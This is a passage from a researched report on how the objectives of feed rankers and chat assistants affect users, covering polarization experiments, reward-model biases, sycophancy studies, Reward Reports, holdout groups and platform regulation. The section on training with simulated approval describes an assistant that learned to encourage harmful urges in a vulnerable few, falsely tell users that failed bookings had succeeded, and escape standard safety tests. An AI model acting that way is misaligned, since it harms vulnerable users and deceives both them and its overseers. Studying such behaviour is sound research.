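| Gauthier and colleagues | The whole feed, in both directions | No detectable change |
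| Piccardi and colleagues, posts moved down | Order only | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues, posts inserted | Hostile posts added | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Stray and colleagues, two reordering methods | Order only | 0.029 SD lower, not significant |
| Stray and colleagues, three other methods | Posts added or replaced | 0.011 to 0.044 SD lower |

The asymmetry between switching on and switching off doesn't resolve this conflict. It could explain why opinions on policy and current events might change in only one direction, but affective polarization on X didn't change in either direction, so there was no effect that could have persisted after switching off.

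A better explanation is that the experiments changed exposure to hostile posts by very different amounts. Piccardi and colleagues cut it by 91%. Switching to a chronological feed removes some hostile posts but keeps all those from accounts a person follows. If the switch removed a fifth of hostile posts, and the effect were proportional, people would become about half a degree warmer, which could easily go undetected. But the effect may well not be proportional, because inserting hostile posts increased exposure by only 23% and had at least as large an effect as the 91% cut.

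Time spent on the altered feed may matter too. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, participants were asked to use X only through a web browser and had the feed open for an average of 44 minutes a day. Participants in the longer experiment averaged about three minutes a day on X on their computers, including those who rarely or never used it. When Stray and colleagues left out everyone who had used X before the rankings changed, the fall in polarization shrank from 0.027 to 0.015 SD and was no longer significant. The smaller sample makes this comparison uncertain, but the smaller fall fits the lack of any effect in the Facebook and Instagram experiment.

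Stray and colleagues note that their 1.5 degrees is close to the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment on X, and suggest that the findings may be replicable. But the two figures measure different things. Piccardi's is for warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between ratings of the two parties, and about half of that change came from people cooling towards their own party. The later study tested a different intervention, though it supports the general finding that changing a feed can slightly reduce partisan dislike.

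### How large the effects are

A 0.027 SD reduction in polarization is very small for any one person. If polarization scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person with a normal one about 51% of the time, compared with 50% if the feed had no effect. Gauthier's 0.12 SD shift in political opinions is more than four times as large, but most people's views would still be much the same.

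Both groups of researchers who altered feeds with extensions compare their results with the long rise of partisan hostility in the United States. They equate 2.1 degrees with about three years of that rise, and 1.5 degrees with about two and a half. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but readers could wrongly take it to mean that a week of reordering undid three years of rising hostility. Piccardi's final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show how long the effect lasted.

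Stray and colleagues have better evidence on duration. Their last survey came three to four months after most people's feeds changed (the six months in their summary cover the whole study). They cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, and they expect the effect to last as long as the ranking does. They also cite a review in which other depolarization methods, mostly single sessions, shifted feelings by an average of 5.4 degrees. A platform could apply a smaller effect to every user every day, which would be impractical with workshops.

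### Dropouts and desktop computers

The people who finish these experiments are unusual. Stray and colleagues showed a screening survey to more than 250,000 people. About 17,000 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. In the other two experiments on X, roughly a fifth to a quarter of participants dropped out.

All three teams found similar dropout rates among people with altered and unaltered feeds. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because people in the two groups can leave for different reasons. Suppose 20 of 100 people leave each group, but those with unaltered feeds leave because they are busy and those with altered feeds leave because the new posts infuriate them. The altered-feed group would then look calmer at the end even if the new feed had calmed nobody. Gauthier and colleagues calculated how much unequal dropout could have distorted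 their results, and concluded that it did not matter much. Stray and colleagues checked that people with similar backgrounds were equally likely to answer the surveys in both groups, but this check can't detect differences in how people reacted to the feed.

Browser extensions also don't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Stray and colleagues recruited people who said at least 30% of their social media use was on a desktop. About half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded an average of less than nine minutes a day on the three sites. Most of what many participants saw was therefore unchanged. The researchers reasonably expect a larger effect if the new ranking also covered phones, but heavy phone users may react differently, which the experiment didn't test.

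Gauthier and colleagues asked people to change a setting in their own accounts, so they had to rely on participants to keep to the assigned feed. In the study, 85% said they had mostly or always done so. Guess and colleagues avoided this problem because Meta could change the feeds directly. Researchers who work independently of a platform can observe less, but those who work with one depend on it for access. Gauthier and colleagues also warn that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling the researchers. The experiment would then compare the chronological feed with an algorithm that people may not normally use.

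### Effects on authors and other readers

These experiments changed what participants read but not who read their posts. Someone whose feed had become calmer could still write an insult and get as many likes as before. The people who wrote the posts they saw had no reason to change either. Suppose a columnist has 100,000 readers, and a trial moves her angriest posts down for 100 of them. She can lose at most 0.1% of her audience, which she won't notice. If the platform did the same for everyone, those posts could lose most of their readers. She might then write more calmly, move to another platform, or learn which insults the classifier misses.

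Stray and colleagues expect such responses to make the benefits larger, because creators would adapt to a ranking that favours constructive posts, and less polarized readers would share less polarizing material. Complaints from European parties that Facebook's formula had pushed them towards negative posts offer some support, since they suggest that a different formula might discourage attacks. But Goodhart's law applies to classifiers too, and one that rewards constructive posts may work badly once people write to score well on it.

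If participants with calmer feeds share fewer hostile posts, their friends and followers in the control group may see fewer too. The difference between the groups then shrinks, even though the new ranking is helping both. Models of popularity rankings include such feedback, but a trial that treats participants as independent of one another can't measure it.

The same problem affects the null results for chronological feeds. A person who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who write for an audience with algorithmic feeds. Guess and colleagues could therefore have found no effect on individuals even if algorithmic ranking had made politics more hostile for everyone.

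To measure this, a company would have to change the ranking for whole communities or countries and compare them with others. This is technically possible, since Facebook has used different formulas in different countries. But an experiment on 20 countries would have only 20 cases to compare, however many people lived in them, and one bitter election could outweigh the effect of the ranking.

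## Controlled tests of chat assistants and reward models

Researchers can use a browser extension to test a different ordering of a feed, but to test a different objective for a chat assistant they have to train another model. They have therefore mostly tested separate steps: which answers reward models score highly, what a language model learns when users' approval is its reward, and how flattering answers affect the people who read them.

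### How a reward model learns from choices

Developers usually begin with pairs of answers to the same prompt. Hired workers mark the answer they prefer in each pair, following the developers' guidelines on qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model then learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which one people will choose. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, explain that this training typically relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If *d* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then

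probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. A gap of zero would mean 50%, and a gap of 3 would mean 95%. Training then widens the gap a little if a worker picks A, but narrows it by more if the worker picks B, because the model had given that choice a probability of only 27%. When three quarters of workers prefer A, the gap settles at about 1.1.

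The reward model is trained only to predict these choices, and the formula doesn't include the reasons for them. A gap of 1.1 could mean that three in four workers found A more accurate, or that three in four found it more flattering.

Developers then train the assistant to give answers with high scores, while limiting how far it moves from the model they started with. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly the scores count, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a flattering answer and a candid one start out equally likely, and the flattering one scores 1 point more because 73% of people prefer it. At β = 1, the trained assistant gives the flattering answer 73% of the time. At β = 3, it does so 95% of the time and gives the candid answer only 5% of the time, although 27% of people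 prefer it.

### Scoring every one-word answer

In 2025, Christian and colleagues tested ten open reward models that did well on a public benchmark, because no major AI company had released one at the time. Other developers had built the ten from Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 models. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. A token is a word or a fragment of text, and each vocabulary has roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

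Two reward models from the same developer ranked words quite differently. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to scraps of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appeared mainly in answers that workers had rejected as harmful, so training lowered their scores. Developers had documented their data too poorly for anyone to check this.

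The researchers also compared the scores with 1.8 million choices by visitors to EloEverything, a website where people say which of two things they rank higher. On average, a reward model ordered about 65% of pairs as the visitors did, compared with 50% for guessing. Two reward models ordered about 78% of pairs the same way. Visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th of some 7,500 items, but the reward models ranked that item about 6,600th on average.

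The visitors weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, so some disagreement with them proves little. The disagreement between reward models is more informative, because they all scored the same items on the same question. A developer who swaps one highly rated reward model for another may unintentionally change the assistant's values.

### Values inherited from the base model

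The two reward models that differed over love and freedom had the same developer and preference data but different base models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the base model caused the difference. The study used 54 versions of the question and two lists of words that psychologists associate with "agency" (individual achievement, as in "success" and "skills") and "communion" (relationships, as in "friends" and "family").

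Among the same ten reward models, those built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assigned to the words before they were turned into reward models.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. In a run with 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. More data helped, and about 100,000 comparisons or more seemed enough to offset the difference. That amount did not close the gap in a further test with Qwen, a Chinese family of models.

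This is good evidence that a reward model can acquire values nobody chose. Both versions had the same objective and learned from the same human choices, so reviewing the objective or those choices would not have revealed the cause. A developer who picks a base model for its speed or test scores also determines some of the reward model's values.

The effect of this bias on a finished assistant is less clear. Christian and colleagues infer that the bias carries over, since training favours the answers with the highest scores, but they didn't train an assistant with these reward models. Most requests also have little to do with love or freedom. The bias might affect advice about whether to leave a secure job, but not help with a spreadsheet formula.

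### Training on simulated approval

Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, who had simulated recommenders that shift people's tastes, later helped run a similar test on a chat assistant. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to behave safely and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users.

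In one setting, users talked about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the assistant for encouraging it. In another, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they did not see the failure. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant encouraged the drug use and told users that their tickets were booked. It also learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme.

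At first, every simulated user rewarded answers that encouraged harmful behaviour. The researchers then repeated the therapy-like conversations with only 2% of users rewarding them. Every user came with a short description, and the descriptions of that 2% made them sound gullible or dependent. The assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could still do this when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

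Training finds so small a group because treating its members differently increases total approval. Suppose that 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice and two approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs-ups, giving everyone encouragement gets two, and giving each group what it likes gets all 100. A company might be very happy with 98% approval, but training can still raise the score by treating the other two users badly.

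Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. First, they mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, making up as much as 75% of it. This did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, though it improved the model's results on standard safety tests. Second, they used another language model, GPT-4o mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings. In the booking task, the assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded but learned to talk people out of their trips, for example by questioning whether they wanted to go to New York in such weather.

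Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Tests that average over ordinary prompts rarely include the cues that trigger the harmful answers.

The users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers decided what they would reward. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if some real users reward the same things and their ratings are used in training, but not how many such users there are. The researchers found similar behaviour in Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small and old by current standards.

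Related work and later events support parts of the result. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same period by Wen and others, in which training on human judgements taught models to convince real evaluators that wrong answers were right. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, trained partly on users' ratings, is also consistent with the result. But it didn't flatter only a vulnerable few, so it doesn't confirm that models learn to target vulnerable users.

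### Flattering assistants and personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments on people. The researchers first found that 11 widely used models endorsed what a user had done 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. Using only posts that the forum had condemned exaggerates the contrast, because it fixes the human rate at zero, but the researchers report that the finding held against other human judges.

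They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the other, they described a conflict from their own lives to an assistant over eight turns of live chat. The researchers had instructed one version of the assistant to flatter users, and checked that it endorsed them about as often as commercial models do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported two of the three experiments, with 1,604 participants, in a preprint with the same title.

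Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table gives the average difference between the flattering and critical versions on a seven-point scale:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
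| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. The messages are a more concrete measure than a rating, but the researchers treated this analysis as exploratory.

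People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the flattering assistant more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The flattering version made people less willing to apologise, but they would probably have given it more thumbs-up ratings if asked.

Using a machine-like tone instead of a warm one did not significantly reduce the effect of flattery on people's judgement. Neither did believing that an AI had written the reply, although people who believed this trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it. Labels on AI advice are therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?* reports that participants rated flattering and non-flattering assistants as equally objective, so they may also have trouble recognising flattery.

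The experiments had no neutral assistant and no group that received no advice. In the live chat, the published differences imply that average willingness to repair was roughly 4.4 after flattery and 4.9 after criticism. Without a baseline, this gap could mean that flattery lowered willingness, that criticism raised it, or both. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The choice of assistant affected what people intended to do, but the result can't show that using a flattering one is worse than using none.

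More willingness to apologise isn't always better, because some participants may have been in the right, and the assistant in the live chat heard only one side. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not measure whether anyone later made up with a friend.

### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long trial that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. The heaviest users fared worst, but the trial didn't vary flattery.

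By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but they spent slightly less time socialising with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't separate its effects from those of holidays or the season.

Fang and colleagues reported in the March 2025 version of their paper that people in the voice groups were a little less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people in the text groups. People assigned personal topics were a little lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. The differences in loneliness were very small, and the researchers calculated them by comparing people who had spent equal time with the chatbot. This weakens the advantage of random assignment, because the assignment itself affected how much time people spent. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Comparing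 people who spent six minutes a day therefore means comparing unusually keen text users with typical users of the expressive voice, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

Heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent on ChatGPT and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues controlled for their scores at the start. So the result can't be explained entirely by lonely people using ChatGPT more from the first day. But some people could have become lonelier during the month for another reason, such as a breakup, and then started using it more. Only an experiment that randomly assigned the amount of use could rule this out.

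### From reward signal to user

Critics of flattering assistants often describe a loop. People reward flattery, training makes the assistant more flattering, the flattery changes how people behave, and they come back and reward it again. The evidence for each link differs:

| Link | Tested | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| People's choices shape the reward model | Yes, in open models, where the base model also matters | That companies' private reward models behave similarly |
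| Rewarding approval makes an assistant more flattering or deceptive | Yes, mostly with simulated users | How much of the flattery in current products comes from this |
| Flattery changes people's judgement | Yes, immediately after reading or chatting | That the change lasts and affects what they do |
| People reward flattery | Yes, in ratings of quality and stated intentions to return | That companies then train on those ratings without correcting for it |
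| Long use causes loneliness or dependence | No, only a correlation | That heavy use, or flattery, is the cause |

Some writers treat the whole loop as established. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in *Science*, credits experiments by Cheng and colleagues with showing a causal link between "model alignment strategies and downstream human behavior". But Cheng and colleagues made their assistant flattering by modifying it for the experiment, not by training it on users' approval. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with chatbots, is more careful and calls it a hypothesis that sycophancy comes from training on human feedback. Base models learn from text in which people often agree with one another, so some of the flattery could precede any reward.

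Evidence on the later links is also mostly correlational. *Characterizing the spiral* cites work by Moore and others, who found that conversations tended to last longer when a chatbot endorsed a user's delusions. Endorsement may keep people talking, but longer conversations also give a chatbot more chances to endorse something. In *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning*, students who saw their AI tutor as more agreeable were more dependent on AI and less autonomous, but dependent students might simply see their tutor as more agreeable. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, separates harms that researchers have observed from those they infer from companies' incentives, and treats the inferred harms as hypotheses to test.

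Even if every link holds, the effect of a particular reward signal could be small. Cheng and colleagues compared an assistant that endorsed people with one that criticised them, a much larger difference than changing a reward's weight would normally produce. Suppose giving more weight to thumbs-up ratings raises the share of flattering replies from 50% to 60%. If the effect is proportional, average willingness to repair a conflict would fall by a tenth of the 0.49-point difference between the two assistants, or about 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. That small average effect could still include serious harm to a few people, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

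In a direct test, researchers would train two assistants that differ only in how much weight their training gives to users' approval, randomly assign people to use one or the other for several months, and ask them about their relationships as well as their satisfaction. Outside researchers could do this with a small open model. For a product such as ChatGPT, only the company could run the test, by extending the A/B tests it already runs.

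## Written review and disclosure of objectives

Unlike outsiders, a company could run a long test of its chat assistant, but interviews with developers suggest that few teams look for effects outside their usual measures. To get companies to look for these effects, researchers and lawmakers have proposed that they write down why they chose an objective, keep some users on an old version for a year, or publish how their systems rank posts. There are good reasons for each proposal, but much less evidence that any of them leads companies to choose better objectives.

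### Reward Reports

A Reward Report is a document in which designers record what a system optimizes, why they chose that objective and what would make them reconsider it. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues proposed these reports in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) because most documentation describes a model or dataset at one moment, while deployed systems and their surroundings keep changing.

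Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback. A navigation app shows control feedback when it sends drivers around a crash, behaviour feedback when its engineers retrain it on the latest journey times, and exogenous feedback when a town annoyed by the diverted cars installs speed bumps. Designers can't list every such reaction before launch, so they want designers to revisit the system's report on set dates and after particular events.

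The report has six sections:

| Section | What the designers record |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when the objective is in force and whom to contact |
| Optimization intent | The purpose, the measures in the objective, the measures they monitor but left out, and known failures |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected, how the system explains its decisions and how people can contest them |
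| Implementation | How they built the objective and scaled its terms, where the data come from, and the limitations |
| Evaluation | The tests before launch, how well these predict real use, and the standards the system must meet |
| System maintenance | Review dates, events that trigger an earlier review, and a log of changes |

Under "optimization intent", designers also explain why they left a monitored measure out of the objective. According to the scrutiny claim, companies rarely ask a similar question. In an earlier white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argued that designers should answer such questions before launch and that third parties should be able to audit the answers.

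One of the examples is an imagined traffic controller that advises self-driving cars near a motorway exit in California. At each step of the simulation used to train it, the controller earns

25 − |25 − average speed| − 0.1 × (total shortfall in following gaps)

Speed is in metres per second, and a car's shortfall is how far its gap to the car in front falls below one second. A car that follows at half a second therefore lowers the score by 0.05 points, the same as slowing all the traffic by 0.05 metres per second. A crash lowers the score much more, because it ends the simulation and forfeits all later points. A road-safety engineer who reads the formula might still want a larger penalty for tailgating.

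The example also shows how a log of changes would work. The designers first simulate 500 metres of road. After deployment, the controller earns less reward than the simulation predicted. This triggers a technical review, and the designers extend the simulated road to 800 metres.

### The report on BlenderBot 3

Gilbert and colleagues also wrote a report on a real system, the chatbot BlenderBot 3, which Meta released in August 2022. They worked from public documents, with help from Meta's designers. Users could rate each message with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Meta planned to use the ratings in later training.

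The report is most useful for the gaps it exposes. Meta had not said how often it would retrain the model, what would prompt retraining, or how it would weigh users' ratings against those of paid workers. Users could directly contest what the chatbot said only by voting a message down. They gave a thumbs-up to only about 4% of the largest model's messages, so the ratings may mostly reflect unusually good or bad answers. A team that trained on the ratings without noticing this could misjudge the other 96% of messages.

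The document is less clear about the objective itself. One section lists three possible goals: keeping up a conversation, learning from feedback, and combining the two safely. A later section describes the reward as minimizing safety risk. The entry on how the designers measure the reward is blank. Some of this vagueness probably comes from Meta's documents, but a reader still can't tell how the company would trade one goal against another.

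As of January 2023, Meta had not updated the chatbot, so the log had no changes to record. Gilbert and colleagues don't test whether teams that write these reports choose different objectives from teams that don't. Their example shows that outsiders can use the format to find unanswered questions, which is somewhat useful, but Meta didn't have to answer them.

### A specimen for a comment weight

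A report on a single weight could fit on one page. This invented specimen is for an app on which neighbours ask one another for help:

| Entry | Weight on comments |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help residents get practical answers from people nearby |
| Number chosen | 2 points for a predicted comment and 1 for a predicted like (previously 1 each) |
| Alternatives rejected | A weight of 1, because too many questions went unanswered; a weight of 5, because abuse reports rose by 12% in a two-week test; counting only replies marked "helpful", because few people mark them |
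| People affected | Readers, people who post, volunteer moderators, local businesses, and residents who appear in posts but don't use the app |
| Measures outside the objective | Abuse reports, moderators' hours, and a monthly survey on whether people regret their time on the app |
| Date | In force from 1 March, with a review on 1 September |
| Triggers for an earlier review | Abuse reports 10% higher than in a group kept on the old weight; a formal complaint from moderators; a redesign of the comment button |
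| Person responsible | The head of the feed team, who must answer moderators' complaints within 14 days |

The entries let a reader check the reasoning. Raising the weight from 1 to 5 increased abuse reports by 12%. If the effect is proportional, raising it from 1 to 2 would increase them by about 3%, which is too little to trigger a review. The company has in effect decided to accept that much extra abuse in return for more answers. A moderator who disagrees can now object to that specific trade-off instead of complaining that the app has become unpleasant.

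The triggers matter because even a careful review before launch can miss the problem. Liu and Dean (2022), in *Engineering a Safer Recommender System*, discuss Facebook's decision to favour posts with long comments. They think it plausible that long comments had little connection with hostile posts while staff were developing the metric, and that people's behaviour strengthened the connection after launch. In that case, no analysis of the earlier data would have revealed the problem. They don't test this explanation.

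A trigger is also useless if nobody has to act on it. Facebook's staff proposed cutting the weight on angry reactions, then waited more than a year for the change. A written deadline would have made the delay more obvious to colleagues, but it would not have given the staff any power over the executives who could refuse the cut.

### Long-term holdout groups

The first trigger in the specimen requires what companies call a holdout group, a group of people who still have the old weight. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) recommends that every platform keep one for at least 12 months, start a new one each year, publish the overall results and let an independent auditor check them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute convened the 16 specialists who wrote the report, including Narayanan, Stray, Thorburn and Sigerson.

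YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos shows why a two-week test may be too short to reveal a change's lasting effect. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) quotes Cristos Goodrow recalling that the demotion had lowered watch time by half a percent after three weeks. After three months, watch time had recovered and then risen. YouTube kept the policy through the early loss because its managers thought it was better for viewers.

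Two effects that work at different speeds can produce this pattern. For example, removing clickbait might immediately cut watch time by 0.5%, while viewers' growing trust eventually adds 1%, with half of the remaining gain arriving every four weeks. The net effect would be a loss of about 0.2% after two weeks, no change after four weeks and a gain of about 0.4% after twelve.

Holdouts can also reveal many small effects that add up. Goodrow said that in 2016 YouTube's engineers found around 150 small improvements in watch time, some of only 0.2%. Suppose that each of 150 changes also reduced viewers' sleep by 30 seconds a night. A test of any single change would probably miss that, but together the changes would make viewers lose 75 minutes a night. Anyone who asked both current users and a group kept on last year's version about their sleep would notice the difference.

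Moehring and colleagues would have platforms compare at least three things:

- the share of people in each group who still use the service daily after one, six and twelve months
- what people say in surveys or interviews about their good and bad experiences
- broader benefits and harms, such as changes in well-being or conflict

The holdout group need not be large. Suppose 60% of users open an app on a given day, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point at the 5% significance level. If it compares the holdout group with all other users, the group needs about 19,000 people. But a random sample of that size would include only about 19 of the heaviest 0.1% of users, who may be most at risk. Moehring and colleagues therefore recommend oversampling heavy users, minors and other groups for which there is evidence of greater harm.

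Companies will object that they must maintain an old system alongside the new one and may have to continue an experiment whose early results look bad. This objection is weak for large platforms, since many already keep holdout groups. Meta withheld advertisements from some users for years, and Twitter did the same with personalized feeds. The objection is stronger for a company with 50,000 users, which can't spare 19,000 of them. People in the holdout may also miss an improvement, so Moehring and colleagues would exempt changes meant only to prevent direct and immediate harm, such as those that reduce suicidal thoughts.

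The auditor is needed because a company could make its new version look good by neglecting the old one. If engineers stop retraining the models that serve the holdout group, that group's feed will get worse for reasons unrelated to the new design.

Even an honest annual holdout tests a year's changes, not the objective behind them. If both versions rank posts by predicted engagement, and this harms both groups equally, the comparison will not detect the harm. The holdout also can't show which of the year's changes caused a difference. Moehring and colleagues regard this partly as an advantage, because companies can publish the result without revealing their product plans. A team that wants to test a change in the weight given to comments still needs a separate group on the old weight. Like ordinary A/B tests, both designs miss effects that reach both groups.

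### What a long test should measure

Moehring and colleagues want platforms to pursue "long-term user value", by which they mean the preferences and aspirations people hold on reflection. They consider users' own settings the best evidence, though only a fraction of people change them. Platforms could also use surveys, predictions of how other people would answer them, the accounts people choose to follow, or small panels of users who discuss the question at length. Widespread regret or loss of self-control would suggest the design is failing.

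This leaves companies a lot of freedom. Moehring and colleagues say evidence of value should come from desires people have explicitly expressed, but they also list daily active use among the measures a platform might report. A company could therefore present its retention figures as user value and count someone who can't stop checking the app as a success. As a safeguard, Moehring and colleagues suggest that public authorities run independent surveys across several platforms. Regulators in Britain and Australia already survey people about their experiences online.

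User value also leaves out people who don't use the product. Stray's 2020 proposal is wider, because it starts from the well-being of a community, which may be a town or a group with a shared interest. A company would follow four steps:

1. identify the community that its system affects and involve its members
2. choose a useful measure of their well-being with them
3. use the measure to judge managers, to train the algorithm, or both
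4. check the results and adapt

He suggests starting from established measures. One is the Better Life Index, published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its indicators include the quality of people's support networks, voter turnout and whether people feel safe walking alone at night. Specialists have already debated what such measures should include, so a product team doesn't have to invent its own definition of a good life.

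Most of these indicators change too slowly to train a ranking formula. Voter turnout, for example, is known only after an election and depends on many things besides a news app. Step three allows for this, because a company can judge a team by a measure without having software maximise it. The team might then decide that the best way to improve the measure is to drop algorithmic ranking altogether. For faster evidence, the team could ask people inside and outside a holdout group to rate their life satisfaction on the standard scale from 0 to 10.

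Stray's main examples, Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" and YouTube's satisfaction surveys, show that large companies will adopt such measures, even at some loss. Facebook told investors that changes to its video recommendations had cut time on the site by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. But Stray noted that there was no public account of whether users then reported more meaningful interactions. Documents leaked the following year described feeds that many users thought had got worse. Facebook had carried out something like steps two and three, and its slow response to what its staff found shows the importance of step four. Stray leaves open how best to involve communities and what the process would cost a business.

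### Publishing the weights

Moehring and colleagues also want platforms to publish the data and weights their recommenders use, how they measure long-term value, and the targets they use to judge the teams responsible. The targets may be the most revealing of these. Goodrow's engineers looked for gains of 0.2% because the company had set a target of a billion hours a day.

Raw weights can be misleading because their size depends on the units. If a platform measures viewing time in seconds instead of minutes, dividing the weight by 60 keeps the posts in the same order. Moehring and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its signal across posts. Suppose comments have a weight of 5 and likes a weight of 1, but the standard deviation is 0.01 for predicted comments and 0.08 for predicted likes. The adjusted weights are 0.05 for comments and 0.08 for likes, so likes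 influence the order more, despite their smaller raw weight.

Companies may claim that exact weights are trade secrets. As a compromise, platforms would publish only the quartile each weight falls in, along with the overall distribution of weights. This keeps the exact weights secret, but a company could double a weight already in the top quartile without changing its published quartile. The distribution might show that some weight had changed, but not which one.

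Publication could also help spammers and publishers game the ranking, though publishing broad bands would help them less than publishing exact numbers. Secrecy gives limited protection, because publishers can see which posts do well, as BuzzFeed's chief executive did under Facebook's 2018 formula. Platforms might also publish one set of team targets and use another internally, so Moehring and colleagues want auditors to have access to both.

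Some systems have no simple list of weights because a neural network produces the final score. For these systems, the platform would explain how it defined value when training the network, including how it built any reward signal.

X has instead published the code for its For You feed. Engineers can study how the parts fit together, which a list of bands would not show. But a Reward Report would also record which alternatives the staff rejected, whom they consulted and what would make them change a number, which source code normally doesn't.

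### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Under Article 27, platforms must disclose the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms of service. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of disinformation or harm to vulnerable people. Article 38 requires them to offer a version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, which is the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. They must also undergo independent audits.

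When Moehring and colleagues reviewed the Article 27 disclosures in 2025, the documents revealed little about objectives. Platforms listed the signals they used, but only TikTok and Snap said anything about which signals counted most, and both named engagement. No platform gave the relative weights of its predictions or the metrics it used to judge its recommender. A reader could learn that a platform used comments to rank its feed, but not how much a comment counted relative to a like.

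Article 38 gives users more choice over what data a feed uses than over what it optimizes for. A feed that shows everyone in a country the most-liked posts of the day needs no user profiles but still rewards engagement. In practice, most platforms offer chronological or other unpersonalized feeds, which are often hard to find and which few people use. Moehring and colleagues worry that people who try these feeds will dislike them and switch back, and that companies will then claim users prefer ranking by engagement. They would rather platforms be required to offer at least one alternative designed for long-term value.

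The duty to assess risks comes closest to a review of the objective, because a platform can't properly assess how its recommender spreads disinformation without examining what the recommender rewards. By March 2025 the European Commission had opened several inquiries into platforms' recommenders but concluded none, and no decision had established whether a platform could satisfy the law by adding filters without changing the recommender's objective.

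### American laws and the First Amendment

In the United States, legislators in 35 states introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024, and more than a dozen became law. A 2024 Minnesota law comes unusually close to a review of objectives. It requires platforms to disclose whether and how they assess the quality of content and users' stated preferences, and how they weigh these against engagement. Platforms must also disclose experiments on more than 1,000 users, including any negative effects.

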